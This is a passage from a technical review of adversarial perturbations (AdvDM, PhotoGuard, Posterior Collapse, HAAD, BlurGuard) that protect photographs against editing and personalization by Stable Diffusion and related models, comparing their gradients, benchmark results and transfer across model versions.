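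The failure of the direct attack on the latent is hard to interpret, because its budget was about as large as the latent change that ordinary attacks cause through the encoder. If only the size of the change mattered, both attacks should disrupt the edit. The two attacks may move the latent in different directions, or the tests may measure different things. Xue and colleagues counted the direct attack as a failure when the edit still resembled the decoded, perturbed latent. This resemblance shows that the denoising network adds little damage of its own, but the latent may already have been damaged. They present these results as example images, without measurements.

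The encoder can't fully explain the results either, because they change so much with the choice of denoising network. Perhaps the encoder makes large latent changes possible and the loss determines their direction, which would explain why both components matter. On version 1.4, AdvDM 800–900 beat the encoder attack under the same pixel budget. So some latent changes disrupt editing more than others, and a well-chosen denoising network can help find them.

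This also helps explain why lowering the noise-prediction loss can protect an image. Xue and colleagues suggest that lowering the loss moves the latent towards an average of the training images, which would explain why the edits are blurred. Raising the loss moves the latent away from that average and produces chaotic patterns. In both cases, the encoder gives the editing pipeline a latent that no longer represents the photograph well.

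### Leaving out the denoising network's derivatives

If the encoder is the vulnerable component, the protector may not need an exact gradient through the denoising network. Xue and colleagues simplify the AdvDM gradient by dropping J_n, the network's matrix of derivatives, which leaves

g = λ_t · √ᾱ_t · J_Eᵀ · (n_θ(x_t, t) − n)

where λ_t is a positive weight that depends only on the timestep, so it has no effect on the sign. The idea comes from score distillation, a technique for generating 3D objects with an image diffusion model. In each iteration, the protector still runs the denoising network once to get its prediction. The error in that prediction then goes straight back through the encoder, so the computer need not store the network's intermediate results.

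This roughly halves memory use and running time. With 100 iterations, AdvDM needed about 16 GB of graphics memory and 65 seconds per image, while the simplified version needed 8 GB and 30 seconds. The FID values below come from image variation at three increasing edit strengths, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. "Raising" and "lowering" refer to the noise-prediction loss.

| Method | Lowest strength | Middle strength | Highest strength |
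|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.4 | 72.7 | 83.9 |
| AdvDM, raising | 251.8 | 254.3 | 297.3 |
| Simplified, raising | 242.5 | 256.8 | 299.3 |
| AdvDM, lowering | 199.5 | 211.0 | 221.1 |
| Simplified, lowering | 206.0 | 220.2 | 231.6 |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | 342.5 | 369.2 | 375.3 |

Leaving out the derivatives made little difference in either direction. The encoder attack, which ignores the denoising network, had the highest FID at every strength. Human judges disagreed with that ranking when Xue and colleagues asked 53 people to rank the protections, with 5 points for the strongest and 1 for the weakest. The simplified attack that lowers the loss scored 4.34, PhotoGuard 3.23 and AdvDM 2.03. FID may overstate the encoder attack's advantage because that attack leaves the same target pattern on every edit, which moves the whole set of images away from the originals.

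A simple model suggests when the simplification should be accurate. Suppose that the latents vary along some direction according to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s², and that the network is an ideal denoiser. Its derivative along that direction is then

√(1 − ᾱ_t) / (ᾱ_t · s² + 1 − ᾱ_t)

At t = 100, this derivative is 0.03 for a direction with s² = 10 and 2.9 for one with s² = 0.01. The full gradient therefore suppresses the directions in which latents vary most and amplifies those in which they hardly vary. At t = 900, the derivatives for the same two directions are 0.88 and 1.01, so replacing J_n with the identity matrix barely changes the gradient.

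In the same model, the prediction error n_θ − n is proportional to

√(ᾱ_t(1 − ᾱ_t)) · z − ᾱ_t · s² · n

where z is the value of the latent along that direction. The part with z stays the same from one iteration to the next, while the part with n changes at random. For s = 1, the stable part is typically about a third as large as the random part at t = 100 and about eight times as large at t = 900. The model therefore supports the comparison of AdvDM at large t with an untargeted encoder attack.

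This account attributes the preference for large timesteps to the gradient's consistency and the encoder's vulnerability, not directly to smoothness. Stable Diffusion's latents are not normally distributed, so the numbers are only illustrative. One could test the account by running the simplified attack with timesteps from 801 to 900. If the model is roughly right, the attack should do about as well as AdvDM 800–900 with half the computation. Chen and colleagues tested only the version that lowers the loss, over the full range of timesteps, and it reached an FID of 175.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

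The encoder attack's advantage may also be limited to editing. Xue and colleagues found that AdvDM and its simplified version, both of which raise the loss, gave the strongest protection in the example images for textual inversion. This suggests the denoising network's errors still give useful information about a target that trains on them.

### Posterior Collapse, an attack on the encoder alone

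Guo and colleagues' Posterior Collapse Attack uses only the encoder of version 1.5, which has 3.39% of the model's parameters. They argue that image-generation models change quickly but many keep similar encoders, so an attack that depends on fewer components should stay useful for longer.

So far this report has treated the encoder's output as a single latent. Stable Diffusion's encoder actually outputs a normal distribution, with a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for each latent value. The pipeline then draws a latent from this distribution. During training, such encoders sometimes "collapse", which means that they give nearly the same distribution for every image and so convey no information. Guo and colleagues try to cause this at the time of use, by making the encoder's output resemble a fixed distribution with mean zero and a small variance v:

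minimise ½ · Σ [ (σ_i² + μ_i²)/v − 1 + ln(v/σ_i²) ] subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much one differs from the other. The target distribution doesn't depend on the photograph, so the protector doesn't have to choose a target image.

Guo and colleagues set v to 10⁻⁸, and dividing by v makes the μ_i² term far larger than the others. Since PGD ignores the gradient's overall size, the attack in practice mostly reduces the squared length of the mean latent. This closely resembles PhotoGuard's encoder attack with an all-zero target latent. Comparing the two attacks would show whether the probabilistic form adds anything.

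Guo and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five prompts and a perturbation budget of 16/255. It disrupted the edits more than every other method for all five prompts, as measured by perceptual difference (LPIPS). With an empty prompt on version 1.5, it scored an LPIPS of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for PhotoGuard and 0.50 for AdvDM.

With the same prompt and model, however, the new attack had the lowest FID of the five methods, at 135.3, compared with 147.9 for PhotoGuard and 150.2 for AdvDM. It had the lowest FID for three of the five prompts and the highest for only one, "add some snow". LPIPS compares individual pairs of images, while FID compares whole sets, so the attack may change each edit a great deal but make the set as a whole look less unusual than the other methods do. These mixed results make it hard to call the attack stronger in general, but they do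 show that a protector can disrupt editing without loading the denoising network.

### HAAD, which lets part of the denoising network adapt

Other researchers have instead looked for the most useful part of the denoising network. The features in a U-Net's narrow middle block are known as h-space. Earlier work found that moving these features in certain directions changes meaningful properties of the image, such as facial expression. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) uses this block in HAAD, a method that targets fine-tuning.

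In each iteration, HAAD computes the noise-prediction loss for the perturbed image and uses it twice:

1. It changes the weights of the middle block slightly to lower the loss.
2. It changes the image by one PGD step to raise the loss.

All other weights stay fixed. A variant, HAAD-KV, updates only the key and value matrices in the middle block's attention layers, through which the text prompt influences the image. This reduces the number of updated weights from 97 million to 5.2 million.

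HAAD restricts only which part of the surrogate adapts while the protector makes the perturbation. The gradient for the image still passes through the whole denoising network and the encoder, so the method doesn't attack the middle block in isolation, and its name is slightly misleading. HAAD's surrogate therefore resembles the updated surrogates used against DreamBooth, but far fewer of its weights change.

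Xu and colleagues tested perturbations with a budget of just 4/255 on photographs of ten people. The imitator combined LoRA with DreamBooth on version 1.5. The identity score, where lower means better protection, was 0.69 without protection, 0.55 with CAAT, 0.52 with HAAD and 0.51 with HAAD-KV. CAAT is an earlier method that updates attention layers throughout the network. AdvDM scored 0.76, so by this measure its perturbation made the generated faces slightly more like the real person than they were without protection.

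Updating the middle block thus helped a little more than updating attention layers throughout the network, and updating fewer weights did not weaken the protection. But the protection was weak even with HAAD-KV, as a face detector missed a face in only 10% of the generated images.

Xu and colleagues also tried every combination of three Stable Diffusion versions. They scored image quality with CLIP-IQA, which compares an image with a pair of opposing descriptions. In their set-up, a higher score means worse quality, the opposite of Chen and colleagues' convention.

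| Surrogate for HAAD | Target 1.4 | Target 1.5 | Target 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.9 | 21.3 | 19.2 |
| 1.4 | 27.5 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| 1.5 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 30.6 |
| 2.1 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

The matching version was never the best surrogate here either, but it trailed the best one by only 0.3 to 1.8 points. The test used 200 photographs, so the order may be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that each of the three versions worked as a surrogate for the others.

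Version 2.1 is a usable surrogate in this table but did poorly in the editing tests, so its weights alone can't make it a bad surrogate for every purpose. HAAD differs from AdvDM 800–900 in its adapting weights, timesteps and type of target, among other things. If HAAD's code also handled the model's velocity predictions correctly and the code for the editing tests did not, that alone might explain much of the difference.

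### Transfer to SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3

Transfer among Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 models is weak evidence of transfer to models with newly trained encoders. SDXL, a larger successor, keeps the earlier autoencoder's design but retrains its weights. Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net with a transformer and uses latents with 16 channels instead of 4.

Guo and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make perturbations for 100 photographs, then tested them on Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 768 × 768 pixels and SDXL at 1024 × 1024. Posterior Collapse had the strongest effect on both models by all five measures, including FID. PhotoGuard and Mist did moderately well, while AdvDM and its simplified version transferred poorly.

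This ranking supports the encoder as the more transferable component. But Guo and colleagues report only rescaled scores, with the best of the five methods set to 1 and the worst to 0, so the best method would score 1 even if all five barely affected SDXL. The scores therefore show which surrogate to prefer against SDXL, but not how much protection it gives. AdvDM also sampled from the full range of timesteps in this test, so we can't infer from its weak result how well the restricted version would transfer.

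Xu and colleagues tested HAAD perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against Stable Diffusion 3. They saw damage to both faces and artworks in the output, but they call this test preliminary and give only example images. If larger tests confirm the result, part of the effect must transfer even when both the encoder and the denoising network change. This could happen if separately trained encoders share some weaknesses because they learn to compress similar images.

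A protector can test whether a perturbation made with an older encoder affects SDXL's encoder without generating any edits. They can encode the clean and perturbed photographs with SDXL's encoder and measure the distance between the latents, which takes a fraction of a second. Adding random noise of the same size to the clean photograph gives a baseline. If the perturbation moves the latent no further than the noise does, an attack that relies on the old encoder will probably not transfer.

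### Changing the perturbation instead of the surrogate

A perturbation may also fail because it is too closely tied to fine pixel patterns, whichever surrogate the protector used. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) approaches this problem through purification. The protector must commit to one perturbation, while the editor can try several purification methods and keep the best result, so *BlurGuard* evaluates a protection by its worst case for each image.

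Researchers found that existing attacks add an unnatural amount of power at high spatial frequencies, even when the changes are too small to see. A purification method can therefore remove much of the perturbation without harming the picture.

BlurGuard can be added to an existing attack and leaves the surrogate as it is. It blurs the perturbation before adding it to the image:

x̂ = x + G(δ; σ)

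where G is a Gaussian blur and σ sets its strength. The method learns σ during the attack. To do so, it divides the image's spatial frequencies into bands, calculates the average power in each band with and without the perturbation, and penalises the largest difference:

penalty = max over bands |log(power with perturbation / power without)|

If a perturbation doubles the power in one band, the penalty is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, even if that band contributes almost nothing to the picture. The penalty therefore catches changes that a limit on pixel values would allow.

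BlurGuard uses an automatic segmentation model to divide the photograph into regions, and learns a separate blur strength σ for each. A single strength would waste part of the budget, because fine noise stands out in a clear sky but not in grass.

Across all the purification methods tested, BlurGuard kept up to 93% of its effect on FID, while the best earlier method kept 48%. Kim and colleagues show that the shape of the perturbation can matter a great deal even when the surrogate stays the same. The frequency constraint could also help with transfer between encoders, if encoders respond more similarly to broad patterns than to fine ones. If so, surrogates should be compared under the same frequency constraint, since a surrogate that looks strong may only be producing patterns that its own encoder happens to be sensitive to.

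### Surrogates for editors that read the photograph as context

The choice of architecture matters most when the editor's model takes in the photograph differently from the surrogate. FLUX.1 Kontext, for example, receives the photograph's latent as context at every step, without the noise that image variation adds to it.

The prediction then has the form n_θ(y_t, E(x), t), where y_t is the noisy latent of the emerging edit and x is the protected photograph. FLUX models predict a velocity, but the argument is the same for a noise prediction. Holding y_t fixed, the gradient with respect to the photograph is

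∇L = 2 · J_Eᵀ · J_cᵀ · (n_θ(y_t, E(x), t) − n)

where J_c contains the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the context. The factor √ᾱ_t has gone. A change to the latent now reaches the network at full size at every timestep.

The noise schedule therefore no longer makes the surrogate smoother at large t, so a protector can't carry that rule over from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Curvature can still vary with t, but only because the network uses the context differently at different noise levels.

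Large timesteps may still be the right choice for another reason. At these timesteps, y_t is almost pure noise, so the network has to get nearly all its information about the person or scene from the context, whereas near the end of denoising y_t already contains most of the picture. This fits the gradient measurements that led Shen and colleagues to choose large timesteps for DeContext, their attack on Kontext.

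The context route also gives a perturbation more chances to affect the output. Image variation uses the photograph's latent once, to create the starting point, and later steps can gradually repair the damage, whereas a context-based editor uses the same corrupted latent at every step.

InstructPix2Pix, the older editing model in Chen and colleagues' tests, is a partial precedent because it also receives a clean latent at every step. It was the only one of the six targets on which ordinary AdvDM beat the encoder attack, by about 24 points after 40 iterations when both used version 1.4. The encoder attack reached 181.7 after 500 iterations and AdvDM reached 184.9 after at least as many, so most of the early lead came from AdvDM needing fewer iterations. The two inpainting models also receive clean context, but the encoder attack did better on them from the start. Whether a target receives clean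 context therefore doesn't by itself determine which component to attack.

The surrogate's weights also mattered on InstructPix2Pix, where AdvDM 800–900 reached 188.6 with version 1.4 as the surrogate and 160.7 with version 2.1. InstructPix2Pix was fine-tuned from version 1.5, so this result is easier to explain by shared ancestry than is the surprising success of version 1.4 against 2.1.

As a surrogate for an editor such as Kontext, Stable Diffusion 1.4 has the wrong encoder and denoising network, and it takes in the photograph in the wrong way. With an openly available context-based model, the protector could at least compute gradients through the right kind of input path.
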